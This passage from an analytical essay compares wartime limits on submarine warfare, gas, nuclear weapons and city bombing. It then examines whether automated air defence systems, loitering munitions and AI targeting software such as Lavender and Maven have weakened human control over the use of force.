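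The United States, which lies outside Legro's comparison, is a harder case for the theory. He notes that the American navy had also neglected the submarine, even though it expected to fight Japan, an island country that depended on shipping. By his argument, the navy's culture should have favoured restraint. Yet within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, it ordered unrestricted air and submarine warfare against Japan. The United States had not made a series of small exceptions before then, and it had gone to war in 1917 partly over unrestricted submarine warfare.

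Nobody was punished for breaking the rule on submarine warfare. The Nuremberg tribunal convicted Dönitz of other crimes but declined to base his sentence on his breaches of it, since the British and American navies had fought in the same way. The written rule is still the law.

In a later article, *Which Norms Matter?* (1997), Legro asked whether rules last longer when they are more specific, better established and more widely endorsed, and concluded that these qualities did not explain what happened in the war. The submarine treaty failed first, and the limit on bombing, which rested on no treaty, outlived it by months. This may not count against Schelling's view that clear lines last, because the submarine rule was precise but not simple. It allowed submarines to sink merchant ships under certain conditions, with exceptions for ships that resisted or refused to stop. Often only the submarine's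 captain knew whether he had met the conditions. A rule that lets software act as long as its operator has had time to object has much the same structure.

### Gas in Europe: the incidents that nobody used

Both Britain and Germany prepared for gas warfare, and many people expected it. Gas also rewarded surprise. General Hermann Ochsner, who ran the German chemical troops, thought that an attacker would have a clear advantage over an equally well-prepared defender. By the logic of the security dilemma, each side should have been ready to read any leak as the start of an attack. Legro lists several incidents that could have served as a pretext:

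| Incident | What happened | How commanders responded |
|---|---|---|
| Jasło, Poland, September 1939 | Polish troops defending a bridge used mustard gas, killing and injuring German soldiers | German officers assumed that the Polish high command had not ordered it, and stopped their own Foreign Ministry from using it as propaganda |
| Eastern front, summer 1941 | German units reported five Soviet gas attacks, and twelve soldiers had mustard wounds | Headquarters conceded that one gas bomb might have fallen, and otherwise ignored the reports |
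| Bari, Italy, December 1943 | German bombs hit an American ship carrying 2,000 mustard bombs. Gas poisoned sailors in the water and drifted over the town | The Allies censored the medical reports, then prepared a statement that they would use gas only if the enemy did so first |
| Anzio, Italy, 1944 | A German shell hit an Allied chemical store, and the cloud drifted towards the German lines | The Allied commander told his German counterpart that it was an accident, and the German believed him |
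| Central Germany, April 1945 | An accident at a depot contaminated the country for twenty kilometres around | The German high command wanted to tell the Allies where its stocks were. Hitler refused, but the Allies did not respond with gas |

The Anzio story comes from one official's later recollection. The others come mainly from wartime documents or specialist histories, and they show officers working hard to avoid the obvious conclusion. The British did the same with reports from other theatres. In 1942, the army had little doubt that Japan was using gas in China, but preferred to ignore it because India was vulnerable to gas attack. By 1944, India was no longer in danger, but the Chiefs of Staff still refused to accept the evidence.

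Legro argues that the limit on gas held because the German and British armies disliked the weapon, for different reasons. German doctrine depended on fast movement, but gas slowed advances and clogged supply lines. British officers remembered that in the First World War gas had brought civilian chemists into military affairs and complicated the battlefield. The RAF had more use for gas but did not want it to displace high explosives and incendiaries.

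Churchill was willing to use gas. In 1940, his government planned to spray mustard gas on German troops if they landed on British beaches. In July 1944, with German flying bombs falling on London, he asked for a "cold-blooded" study of gas attacks on Germany. The Chiefs of Staff advised against them, and he gave way, complaining that he could not fight the parsons and the warriors at the same time. This episode is good evidence for Legro's argument, because the armed forces prevailed over a prime minister who was more willing to use gas than they were. Bombing is weaker evidence, because Churchill and the RAF mostly wanted the same thing.

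Price and Tannenwald, in *Norms and Deterrence*, report that historians broadly agree on three things that kept gas off European battlefields: each side threatened to reply in kind, governments and the public abhorred it, and the armed forces were not ready to use it. They argue that these causes were connected, since the forces were unready partly because law and public disgust had kept gas from becoming an ordinary weapon. They also argue that fear of retaliation needs explaining, because both sides could retaliate for the bombing of cities and bombed them anyway.

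Deterrence partly explains why the limit on gas outlasted the limit on bombing. Bombing looked less frightening once cities had survived it, but in 1943 nobody knew what a full gas war would be like. German chemists had developed nerve gases far deadlier than anything the Allies possessed, but Hitler's advisers wrongly believed that the Allies had them too. The British Chiefs of Staff repeatedly worried that a gas attack would bring retaliation somewhere less well defended. Without that threat, the limit on gas might not have lasted through 1944.

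### How "no gas" became the rule

Chance played a large part in making the gas limit simple. At The Hague in 1899, governments banned shells that spread asphyxiating gas before anyone had made one, largely because delegates thought the ban unimportant. Germany breached it on a huge scale from 1915, and others followed. After the war, chemical companies in Britain and the United States wanted tariffs, and chemical warfare departments wanted to survive. Both exaggerated what gas could do, which helped their opponents argue for banning it.

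At the Washington naval conference of 1921–22, a subcommittee of experts unanimously recommended treating gas like any other weapon and forbidding its use only against cities and other large groups of non-combatants. The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, pushed through a complete ban on first use instead. Delegates accepted it partly because they believed it only restated an existing rule. The treaty never came into force, but it became the basis of the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which governments still cite.

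If Hughes had followed the experts' advice, armies would have entered the Second World War with a rule against "some gas", similar to their rule for bombs. Price and Tannenwald treat this history as proof that the taboo on gas did not follow automatically from the nature of the weapon. They also show how precedent strengthened the limit. Each agreement gained authority from an earlier one, even though the earliest had failed badly in the First World War.

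### Ethiopia, China and the Pacific islands

Italy dropped mustard gas on Ethiopian soldiers and villagers in 1935 and 1936, and Japan used gas in China from the late 1930s. Deterrence theory would predict that the limit on gas would fail in these cases, because neither Ethiopia nor China could retaliate in kind.

The ban on gas had also never covered everyone equally. The 1899 declaration applied only in wars between the governments that had signed it, which then counted as the civilised powers. In 1935, Italy argued that Ethiopia did not deserve the rank of a civilised nation. According to a post on Duck of Minerva, the ban also drew on older prohibitions of poison, which rulers had feared because it let the weak kill the strong. The post cites the scholar Ward Thomas's idea that such norms help powerful states keep their power.

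After Italy used gas in Ethiopia, some observers expected gas to be routine in the next European war. It was not, even though the exception had been large and public. Price and Tannenwald suggest that Europeans put colonial war in a separate category, so they did not treat the breach as a precedent for fighting one another. If they are right, the prejudice that had allowed the breach also kept it from spreading. The pattern returned in the 1980s, when Iraq used gas against Iran. In 1988, Iraq's foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, told Europeans that views on the matter differed and that they lived "on a civilized continent".

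The Pacific war is the best case for testing whether a taboo could prevent the use of gas without deterrence. Gas would have been very effective against Japanese soldiers defending caves and tunnels, and Price and Tannenwald argue that Japan could not have threatened serious retaliation. American troops attacked the caves with flamethrowers rather than gas. In June 1943, President Roosevelt had publicly promised that the United States would use gas only if its enemies used it first.

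On 29 May 1945, as American losses mounted on Okinawa, General George Marshall, the army chief of staff, proposed using gas against the last pockets of Japanese resistance. He told the secretary of war that it was no less humane than phosphorus or flamethrowers, and that the army need not use it near civilians. Admiral William Leahy, the president's chief of staff, pointed to Roosevelt's promise. The army continued to study the idea, and Japan surrendered before any president had to decide.

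*Unthinkable and Tragic* (Dolan, 2013) explains such moments with research on how people treat values they consider sacred. Most people refuse even to discuss trading a sacred value for money or convenience. When two sacred values conflict, they find the choice tragic but can make it. Marshall had set the ban on gas against the lives of American soldiers, which made the proposal respectable. A taboo that is very strong against ordinary temptations can therefore be much weaker against a humane-sounding reason for an exception.

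Marshall's proposal to use gas also weakens both of the main theories. By early 1945, he was among the most respected officers in an army that had shown little interest in gas, yet one tactical problem was enough to change his mind, so the army's culture was not a firm barrier. The taboo delayed the question of using gas in the Pacific for more than three years, but the war ended before the question was settled, so we can't tell whether the taboo would have held without deterrence.

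### Nuclear weapons: a limit built after the first use

The limit on using nuclear weapons followed a precedent for using them. Price and Tannenwald describe Hiroshima and Nagasaki as a continuation of the fire raids on Japanese cities with a more efficient weapon. Conventional bombing intensified afterwards, and General Leslie Groves, who headed the bomb project, wanted to drop more atomic bombs as soon as they were ready.

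On 10 August 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, President Truman ordered that no more atomic bombs be dropped without his express permission. He told his Cabinet that he hated the idea of killing another 100,000 people. In 1946, Congress put the weapons programme under a civilian commission, and during the Berlin crisis of 1948, Truman refused to hand the bombs over to the armed forces. These decisions set nuclear weapons apart from other weapons at a time when many officers saw them as just larger bombs.

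In March 1953, Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, agreed that they would somehow have to destroy the "tabu" on atomic weapons, which they were considering using in Korea. According to Price and Tannenwald, public opinion worried the two men more than any material consequences. During a crisis over the Chinese islands of Quemoy and Matsu in 1958, State Department officials who thought Dulles was too keen on nuclear options gave him estimates of how many civilians a small strike would kill, which seems to have made him less interested. Price and Tannenwald speculate that if Eisenhower had been president before Truman, nuclear weapons might have become ordinary.

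Tannenwald's *The Nuclear Taboo* develops the argument by comparing American decisions about Japan, Korea, Vietnam and the 1991 Gulf War. In Vietnam and the Gulf War, the enemy had no nuclear weapons. One official said of the nuclear option in 1991, "We just don't do things like that." Fear of retaliation alone would not explain this attitude.

Deterrence, the rival explanation, fits some of these wars better than others. The United States had a nuclear monopoly until 1949, but it had few bombs and fought no major war in those years. In Korea, it had to consider that the Soviet Union, which had its own bomb by then, might attack American allies. Vietnam carried a risk of war with China. That leaves Iraq in 1991 as the clearest test, but nuclear weapons would have been of little use there. The coalition won in six weeks without them, and General Colin Powell, the senior American officer, later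 wrote that his staff had found it would take a considerable number of small nuclear weapons to badly damage a single dispersed armoured division.

Price and Tannenwald reply that the taboo itself affected how useful nuclear weapons were, because the United States spent heavily on accurate conventional weapons partly to have something its leaders could use. That is plausible, but it makes their theory difficult to refute, because they can attribute restraint to the taboo whether leaders wanted to use nuclear weapons or saw no use for them.

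#### What surveys found

Several experiments have tested whether ordinary people share the nuclear taboo. In *Atomic Aversion*, Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013) gave Americans a story about a terrorist laboratory and two ways to destroy it. When a nuclear and a conventional strike were equally likely to work, about one in five preferred the nuclear strike. When the nuclear strike was twice as likely to work, about half did. Many who opposed it feared setting a precedent that other countries might follow, which is a reason for restraint but not the instinctive horror that "taboo" implies.

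In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), Sagan and Valentino asked people whether they would approve of a nuclear strike on an Iranian city to save 20,000 American soldiers in a stalemated war. Most approved, even if the strike would kill two million civilians. An even larger share would have accepted killing 100,000 civilians with conventional bombs, so the experiment casts as much doubt on the norm against bombing civilians as on the norm against using nuclear weapons. Carpenter and Montgomery repeated the experiment in *The Stopping Power of Norms* (2020) and found less support for such attacks when the survey also raised the law and ethics of war.

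People answering a survey know that nobody will die because of their answers, and they have not spent years among officials who treat nuclear use as unthinkable. Still, the results weaken the part of the theory that relies on public opposition. Eisenhower held back partly because he expected the public to object. If a future president could persuade the public that a strike would save soldiers, that opposition might disappear quickly, and the limit would then depend on officials, allies and the fear of retaliation.

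#### The president's permission

British officers had weakened the limit on bombing cities by widening their target lists without going back to the Cabinet. American officers could not move from conventional to nuclear bombs in the same way, because that decision belonged to the president. From the 1960s, coded locks on many nuclear weapons also made it physically harder to use them without authorization.

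Central control of nuclear weapons has not always been complete. In the late 1950s, Eisenhower gave some commanders advance authority to use them in an emergency, for example if an attack cut them off from Washington. Central control forces any first use to be a conscious decision, but it does not make the person deciding cautious. Recent pledges to keep AI from making that decision assume the same central control.

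The nuclear limit also shows that a treaty isn't essential. Price and Tannenwald contrast it with the ban on gas, which began in law before the weapon existed. Nuclear restraint began in practice, and agreements came later. A treaty banning nuclear weapons has been in force since 2021, but no country that has them has joined it.

### Bombing after 1945

The limit on bombing cities had failed completely by 1945 and did not recover at once. When the Korean War began in 1950, the US government told its air force to attack military targets and avoid fire raids. That November, as China entered the war, General Douglas MacArthur ordered the destruction of every factory, city and village between the front and the Chinese border. Officials kept describing the targets as military, although by the air force's own assessment 18 of North Korea's 22 largest cities were eventually at least half destroyed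 by bombing.

In Vietnam, the bombing rules depended heavily on the place. President Johnson and his advisers picked many of the targets in the North themselves, and they kept aircraft away from the centre of Hanoi and the Chinese border, mainly for fear of drawing in China or the Soviet Union. In South Vietnam, an ally, American aircraft dropped several times as many bombs under much looser rules. As in occupied Europe, the rules were tighter where the people being bombed had foreign protectors who could make trouble, but this time those people lived in the enemy's country.

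American bombing showed signs of a real change by the end of the Vietnam War, when planners were no longer trying to burn a city down. In December 1972, American aircraft dropped about 20,000 tons of bombs on and around Hanoi and Haiphong over eleven days. North Vietnam counted roughly 1,600 civilian deaths. In Dresden in 1945, about 3,900 tons killed up to 25,000 people, or some 80 times as many per ton. The comparison is rough, because many people had left Hanoi, while Dresden suffered a firestorm. But most of the bombs dropped on Hanoi were unguided, so better technology can't explain the difference.

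Governments then wrote much of this into law. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, forbids attacks on civilians and defines a military objective as something that contributes effectively to military action and whose destruction offers a definite advantage. It also forbids treating several separate targets in a city as one, which was how air forces had justified area bombing. The protocol codified the duties to take precautions and avoid excessive civilian harm. The United States has never ratified it, though it accepts many of these rules.

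#### Did precision revive the limit?

Guided weapons made up less than a tenth of the bombs and missiles that American aircraft used against Iraq in 1991 and about two-thirds in 2003. Many scholars believe that norms against harming civilians grew stronger after 1945 and that guided weapons let air forces obey them. Thomas argued that these weapons also took away an excuse, since a force that can hit one building has trouble explaining why it destroyed a street. Others, including Downes, think air forces turned to precision because it worked better.

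Contrary to the usual story, Goddard and Larkin (2023) argue in *The most humane of all weapons* that the norm of sparing civilians won because it suited American air doctrine. In their account, it was not obvious in the 1920s and 1930s that sparing civilians was the right moral test for bombing, and some people defended the threat of terrible destruction as the best way to prevent or shorten wars. American air officers wanted a role of their own that would not openly challenge the army and navy. New bombers and bombsights let them promise accuracy, and they adopted their critics' moral language to defend this doctrine.

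On this account, the officers also changed the meaning of the norm, so that compliance depended on whether an air force had followed a precise method rather than on whether civilians died. That shift helps to explain how American commanders in Europe could still think of themselves as precision bombers while they attacked cities by radar. Goddard and Larkin draw on two related criticisms of the modern rules. Conway-Lanz argues that the test became whether an attacker meant to kill civilians. Dill argues that the rules came to favour striking whatever brings victory efficiently, including targets of political value, over a narrower view that allows strikes only on targets directly connected with the fighting.

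This claim needs qualifying, because the older rules were not purely about results either. The promises of 1939 concerned what air forces aimed at, although the Hague draft had also protected civilians near legitimate targets. The 1977 rule on excessive harm partly restores that protection, but it depends on the harm an attacker expected rather than the harm that occurred.

In Iraq in 2003, American planners needed the secretary of defence's approval for any strike they expected to kill more than about 30 civilians. The rule probably saved lives, since planners changed weapons and timing to stay under the threshold. But it only determined who had to approve a strike. It did not cap the number of deaths, and whether it applied depended on the estimate.

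Estimates can be badly wrong without anyone noticing. For *The Uncounted* (2017), Khan and Gopal visited nearly 150 sites of coalition air strikes in northern Iraq. They found that one strike in five had killed civilians, more than 31 times the rate the coalition had acknowledged. Their sample came from a few areas, so it can't give a figure for the whole war, but it is strong evidence that an air force can follow careful procedures without knowing how many people it is killing.

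The procedure also fails to account for some harm. Price and Tannenwald note that precise attacks on Iraq's electricity and water systems in 1991 led to many civilian deaths from disease and lack of clean water. The people who chose the targets could still say that the attacks had been accurate.

The limit on bombing cities returned, at least for the United States and its allies. No American government since Vietnam has set out to burn a city, and one that did would face objections that hardly existed in 1943. Russian bombing of Grozny and Aleppo shows that the recovery was far from universal. The restored limit is also a better measure of the care taken in choosing and attacking targets than of the harm to civilians. It is a success if the only test is whether the norm exists, but judging it by the number of dead would require evidence that most air forces do not collect.

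### The cases side by side

The table includes the bombing of 1939 to 1945 for comparison. The table's entries are judgments, and a historian could reasonably dispute several of them, especially those on military appetite.

| Case | Shape of the line | Could others see a breach? | Who could authorise it | Military appetite | Fear of retaliation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submarine attacks on merchant ships, from 1939 | Conditions and exceptions | Often not, at sea and at night | Governments, but a captain could act alone | High in Germany, low in Britain at first | Low | Collapsed within weeks |
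| Bombing cities, 1939–45 | "Military objectives", which officials could stretch | The damage, yes; the intention, no | Cabinets and Hitler at first, then often air staffs | High in the RAF, lower in Germany | High at first, then fading | Gave way within a year and kept widening |
| Gas between the main European powers | No gas | Usually, though armies explained small releases away | Heads of government | Low | High | Held |
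| Gas in Ethiopia and China | No gas, but with doubts about whom the rule protected | Yes, but others could ignore it | Italian and Japanese leaders and commanders | Enough to use it | Very low | Broken, without spreading to Europe |
| Gas against Japan, to 1945 | No first use of gas | Yes | The president | Low, then rising | Low | Held until the war ended |
| American nuclear use after 1945 | No nuclear weapons | Unmistakably | The president, with some advance authority to commanders | High in the 1950s, lower later | Limited at first, then very high | Held |
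| American bombing of cities after 1945 | Matters of degree: precautions and "excessive" harm | The damage, yes; the care taken, rarely | Commanders, with higher approval for some strikes | High in Korea, low after Vietnam | Low, except of wider war | Returned in a changed form |

One counterexample is enough to disprove a universal claim, and the wartime cases disprove four. Submarine warfare shows that precise wording and near-universal agreement are not enough to protect a limit. Ethiopia shows that a limit can be seriously breached in one place and still hold elsewhere. The gas incidents show that armed forces don't always push for escalation, and bombing after Vietnam shows that a lost limit can partly return.

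We can't tell from these cases how much each feature matters. The limits that held had a simple line and required a decision by a head of government, but most of them also had reluctant armed forces or a dangerous enemy. Five features with two values each could combine in 32 ways, but the table has only seven rows. Those rows aren't independent, since the same few leaders appear in most of them, and the American government that was still hesitating over using gas in the summer of 1945 had already burned Tokyo. If Japan had fought on into the autumn, the limit on gas might have failed too.

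## Whether each automated weapon has lowered the standard for the next

Navies and armies have had air defence weapons that can find a target and fire by themselves since about 1980, so air defence offers an unusually long record of what happens after commanders let a machine decide. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) argues that decades of this practice have reduced what armed forces count as human control, although no government ever openly decided to reduce it. The paper also argues that operators often cannot properly weigh a decision to fire. That alone would not be erosion, since a weapon could give its operator too little control from the day it entered service.

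Bode (2025), in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*, extends the argument to loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find something to attack, and to decision-support systems. If she is right, governments that accepted a ship's gun for shooting down missiles made it easier to accept software that lists people to kill. She applies her theory with Huelss, that routine practice can create norms, to a particular series of weapons, so each step from one weapon to the next can be checked.

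### From gunner to supervisor

Bode and Watts began by cataloguing 28 air defence systems that at least 60 countries have used. Eleven are short-range, eleven defend a wider area, and six can stop ballistic missiles. For each system, they recorded what it does by itself, how upgrades changed that, how quickly it can fire after detecting a target, and how many targets it can handle at once. They then studied the operators' part in several disasters.

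In the Second World War, gunners kept aircraft in their sights by hand. Jets and guided missiles later left them too little time to do this. After Egyptian boats sank the Israeli destroyer *Eilat* with missiles in 1967, the United States developed Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that can detect, track and shoot at an incoming missile. Most modern systems have a manual mode, in which a person decides when to fire (in the loop), and an automatic mode, in which the system fires within preset limits while a person supervises and can intervene (on the loop). In automatic mode, several short-range systems reportedly fire about six seconds after detecting a target.

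The operator has thus become a supervisor who may have nothing to do for hours and must then understand the situation and overrule the machine within seconds. An American general described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic."

Bode and Watts acknowledge that the catalogue has limits. Much of its information comes from manufacturers' brochures, defence ministries and the press, and armed forces rarely publish their rules for opening fire. It is therefore better evidence of what the systems can do than of what commanders allow them to do.

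Reaction time is also a poor measure of standards, because it depends on the speed of the incoming missile. A short-range system has a range of about 15 kilometres. A subsonic missile flying at 300 metres a second covers that distance in 50 seconds, and one flying at 900 metres a second takes 17 seconds. A slower defensive weapon would not give its operator any more time to think. Better evidence of a falling standard would be a case in which commanders stopped requiring a person to decide even though there was time to do so.

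### Three airliners

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing 290 people. The ship carried Aegis, a new system that combined radar tracking with weapons control. The captain decided to fire about four minutes after the airliner appeared on radar, while his crew was also fighting Iranian gunboats. They told him that the aircraft was descending, although Aegis correctly showed it climbing. He also didn't know that the system had changed the airliner's track number and given the old one to an American naval aircraft.

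Aegis contributed to the confusion, but a person chose to fire, and the crew's worst mistake was misreading a correct display. A nearby frigate without Aegis, the *Sides*, received the same radar data, and its captain held fire because the aircraft wasn't behaving like a warplane. It also mattered that the United States had openly given its captains in the Gulf more freedom to shoot first after an Iraqi aircraft hit the frigate *Stark* in 1987 and killed 37 sailors.

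A Buk missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over eastern Ukraine on 17 July 2014, killing all 298 people on board. Investigators traced the launcher to territory that pro-Russian separatists controlled. The launcher seems to have fired without the command vehicle and larger radar that normally accompany it, so the crew had little way to tell an airliner from a military transport. Russia denies involvement. Nobody has established whether the crew used an automatic mode.

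On 8 January 2020, hours after Iran had attacked American troops in Iraq, an Iranian crew fired two missiles from a Tor-M1 system at Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752, killing all 176 people aboard. Iran blamed human error, saying the operator mistook the airliner for a cruise missile, could not reach his superiors for permission to fire, and had about ten seconds to decide. Bode and Watts think he was probably using manual mode, because an airliner flies too differently from a cruise missile for the software to have confused them.

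These cases support the claim that a person at the controls may not have meaningful control, but they do not show that automation caused the deaths or that control had been better before. Bode and Watts consider the destruction of Korean Air Lines Flight 007 in 1983 a similar case, but a Soviet fighter pilot followed that airliner and shot it down. Frightened people with poor information were already shooting down airliners with little automation.

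### How the Army came to trust Patriot

The American Patriot system provides much stronger evidence that one step towards automation led to another. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) is an account by an Army psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of air defence. An engineer at the manufacturer told him that Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system that the United States briefly deployed in the 1970s to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operated much lower, where it could easily mistake a friendly aircraft for a missile. Early studies found that its software handled unusual cases badly, so the Army at first told crews not to use automatic mode. The designers kept it because it was available and might be useful in a Cold War emergency.

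That changed in 1991, when Iraq fired Scud ballistic missiles at Saudi Arabia and Israel. Crews could not manage each interception quickly enough, so they switched to automatic mode. The Army claimed to have destroyed 79 percent of the Scuds fired at Saudi Arabia and 40 percent of those fired at Israel, although a congressional report later put the figure below 9 percent. The Army came home confident in the automatic mode, then cut training and used less experienced crews. Hawley warned against relying on the system in a 1992 paper but persuaded nobody.

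Hawley has an interest in showing he was right, but other evidence supports him. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes a briefing in which the Army conceded that operators had trained mainly for ballistic missiles over the previous twelve years, and that some of the skills they needed to keep track of other aircraft had "atrophied".

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen:

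- In late March, the software classified a British Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars. The system for identifying friendly aircraft got no reply from the Tornado, and the crew had about a minute to decide.
- After that, commanders kept their launchers on standby so that someone could take a second look before firing. On 2 April, interference between radars produced a false ballistic missile on the screen. An officer ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare, but in automatic mode this caused the system to fire. The interceptor found no missile and hit an American F-18.

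Safeguards that depend on people understanding the machine can fail even when everyone follows orders. The second incident occurred because commanders added a human check without making sure the officer in charge knew how it worked.

The U.S. Army Research Laboratory called Patriot's rate of friendly fire, two of eleven engagements or 18 percent, unacceptable. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, also counted 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft, or roughly one friendly loss for every 20,000 flights. Both numbers are relevant because a system that rarely mistakes a friend for an enemy will still hit friends if enough of them are flying. The Board judged Patriot's defence against missiles a substantial success, but it criticised a largely automatic procedure in which operators "were trained to trust the system's software" and recommended giving them more control.

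By the definitions used here, the decision to use automatic mode against Scuds was not erosion, because it was a visible step and the missiles' speed was a reason for it. The erosion came later, when the Army extended its trust in automatic mode to skies full of friendly aircraft without checking whether that reason still applied. Bode and Watts describe gradual software updates, whereas Hawley describes a sharp jump between two modes. Both accounts can be right if the machine changed suddenly and the crews' habits changed slowly.

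Since 1987, American law has required an affirmative human decision before a missile defence system uses lethal force, but nobody clearly defined what counted as one. Hawley says that in practice decision makers thought a "warm body" at the controls was enough.

But the standard rose again after the second shooting, when the Air Force stopped Patriot crews from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. A similar restriction was still in force in 2017. The Army also taught crews to question the software, though Hawley thinks the training remained too short. The restriction did little harm in 2003 because Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles. Still, the change shows that visible accidents can reverse a loosening that had lasted twelve years.

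### Kargu-2 and the weapons that wait

Loitering munitions date from the 1980s. An early model, Israel's Harpy, circles until it detects an enemy radar, then dives into it without human approval. The anti-personnel models that Bode and Watts later examined can stay airborne for 15 minutes to six hours and fly 5 to 50 kilometres. An operator who launches one may not know exactly what it will hit, and people may have moved into the area by the time it attacks.

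Most manufacturers say that a person remains in or on the loop, but many hint that their weapons could attack without one. Bode calls this a "latent" capability and suggests that an army under pressure may eventually use it.

The Turkish company STM has described its Kargu-2 drone differently over time. Before 2021, STM marketed the drone as having "both autonomous and manual modes" and using deep learning. A United Nations panel report made public in May 2021 alleged that forces affiliated with the Libyan government had used Kargu-2s to attack militias autonomously in March 2020. STM replied that an operator fully carries out every mission.

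The change in wording is documented, but it doesn't show which mode anyone used in Libya. It also weakens the idea that armies and companies had come to accept autonomous killing. STM advertised autonomy to customers but did not want to defend it after a report of an attack on people. If the standard had already fallen that far, STM would have had less reason to deny it.

No published evidence shows that anyone approved loitering munitions because air defence systems already fired automatically. But the Harpy, a loitering munition, is designed to destroy the radars that air defences rely on, so one side's automation gave the other a military reason to automate, whatever either thought about human control.

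### Targeting software in Gaza and Iran

The main question about decision-support systems is how thoroughly the person who signs off checks their recommendations. Yuval Abraham's *'Lavender'*, published by +972 Magazine in April 2024, draws on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said the army used software called Lavender to rate how likely men in Gaza were to belong to armed groups, and that it marked as many as 37,000 people. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target. Officers often checked little more than whether the person was male, although they knew the system was wrong about one time in ten.

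The army replied that it does not use AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said that analysts must examine each target independently. Both sides agree that the tool exists, but the claims about how analysts used it and how long they took rest on anonymous testimony that the army disputes.

Even the officers' account suggests that leaders first changed whom they were willing to kill, and then used automation to do it on a larger scale. Before the war, the officers say, the army attacked a person's home only if that person was a senior commander, and it studied each case at length. After the Hamas attack of October 2023, it extended such attacks to ordinary fighters, which created far more targets than analysts could examine. It then approved wide use of Lavender after testing its accuracy on a sample of several hundred names. Nothing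 suggests that leaders asked whether 90 percent accuracy was enough to serve the purpose of the old procedure.

The American system Maven began in 2017 as a project to find objects in drone video. Katrina Manson's 2024 Bloomberg article *AI Warfare Is Already Here* reports one soldier's estimate that he could approve 80 targets an hour with Maven and 30 without it. That would leave 45 seconds for each target instead of two minutes.

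The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven, now run by Palantir, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. That averages one every 86 seconds, but many teams work at once and may prepare targets weeks ahead, so the average does not measure how carefully anyone checked a particular target.

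One strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children. American officials have told reporters that outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI were to blame, but by late November the Pentagon had not released its findings. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly used Anthropic's model Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know whether Claude played any part in the strike.

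Outdated intelligence can lead to deadly strikes even when AI is not involved. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, after officials relied on outdated maps and databases. To attribute the Minab strike to automation, investigators would have to find, for example, that Maven obscured the age of its information, or that reviewers would have noticed the school if they had faced fewer targets. The Pentagon holds the records that could settle this.

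### Drones that choose in Ukraine

A reporter who had spent time with Ukrainian drone units wrote in AI Frontiers' *How AI Is Eroding the Norms of War* (2025) that people still authorised strikes, though a Ukrainian radio expert thought some Russian drones already chose their own targets. In June 2026, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who runs the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, revealed an earlier test of fully autonomous drones. InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026) describes how the drones flew to the front, switched to a "Terminator" mode and attacked any target they found in a set area. Piloted drones later found a couple of dead Russian soldiers there.

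The killings were inferred from those bodies, and the account comes from the man who supplied the drones, so ntv's *KI soll erstmals eigenständig Soldaten getötet haben* (2026) presents them as a manufacturer's claim. Five months later, Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, treats them as fact and dates the test, which involved ten drones near Bakhmut, to about two years earlier. A claim that comes to be reported as fact can serve as a precedent even if it turns out to be wrong.

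Lrytas' *Lūžio taškas karyboje* (2026) reports that Kokhanovskyy himself called it a test that nobody extended. A Ukrainian commander said that his pilots use only semi-autonomous systems, in which people always make the key decisions. If both are telling the truth, Ukraine crossed a clear line once and then stepped back, which a simple theory of precedent would not predict. Secrecy may have helped, since few people knew about the test and could cite it as a precedent.

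The other case has more physical evidence. On 6 July 2026, a small Russian drone heading for a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia hit a wall, and three civilians died. Ukrainian investigators examined the wreckage from this and other attacks. Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026) reports that the investigators believe they can prove Russia lets AI choose the final target. Castellanos-Jankiewicz adds that people had programmed the drone to attack propane tanks, and that it carried a commercially available Nvidia chip and had no link to an operator.

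The deaths and the wreckage are well documented, but the account of how the drone chose its target comes from Russia's enemy. Even on that account, the AI did not select the three people who died. Russian operators chose a type of target, and the drone searched for one and crashed on the way. The people responsible still chose to send a weapon into a city after giving up the ability to call it back.

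### Which links have evidence

An earlier weapon served as a precedent if officials cited it when they approved a later one, copied its approval rules, or reused a definition written for it. The best examples concern definitions. In 2014, a British defence minister told Parliament that humans assessed every target in British operations and, except with Phalanx, also found the targets. In 2020, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wants a treaty against autonomous weapons, accepted that Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome seemed to remain within meaningful human control. It reasoned that they attack munitions rather than people, operate in controlled conditions, and let a person intervene.

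These statements support Bode and Watts's point that existing weapons shape what people regard as acceptable. But an exception with stated conditions can also limit what comes next, because anyone who uses it to justify an anti-personnel drone has to explain why the conditions no longer matter. The standard would erode if people stopped applying the conditions. One hint of this is Russian advertising that presents the AK-630M-2, an upgraded naval air defence gun, as able to hit troops on shore, though it doesn't establish that crews would let the gun select those troops automatically.

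The remaining links are weaker:

| Earlier step | Later step | Evidence that one influenced the other | Simpler explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguard's firing logic | Patriot's automatic mode | Good for the software, which engineers reused. The Army at first refused to copy the practice. | Reuse was cheap. |
| Patriot against Scuds in 1991 | Trust in Patriot by 2003 | Strong. Hawley and the Army's briefing both describe the change. | Speed explains the automatic mode, but not the weaker training. |
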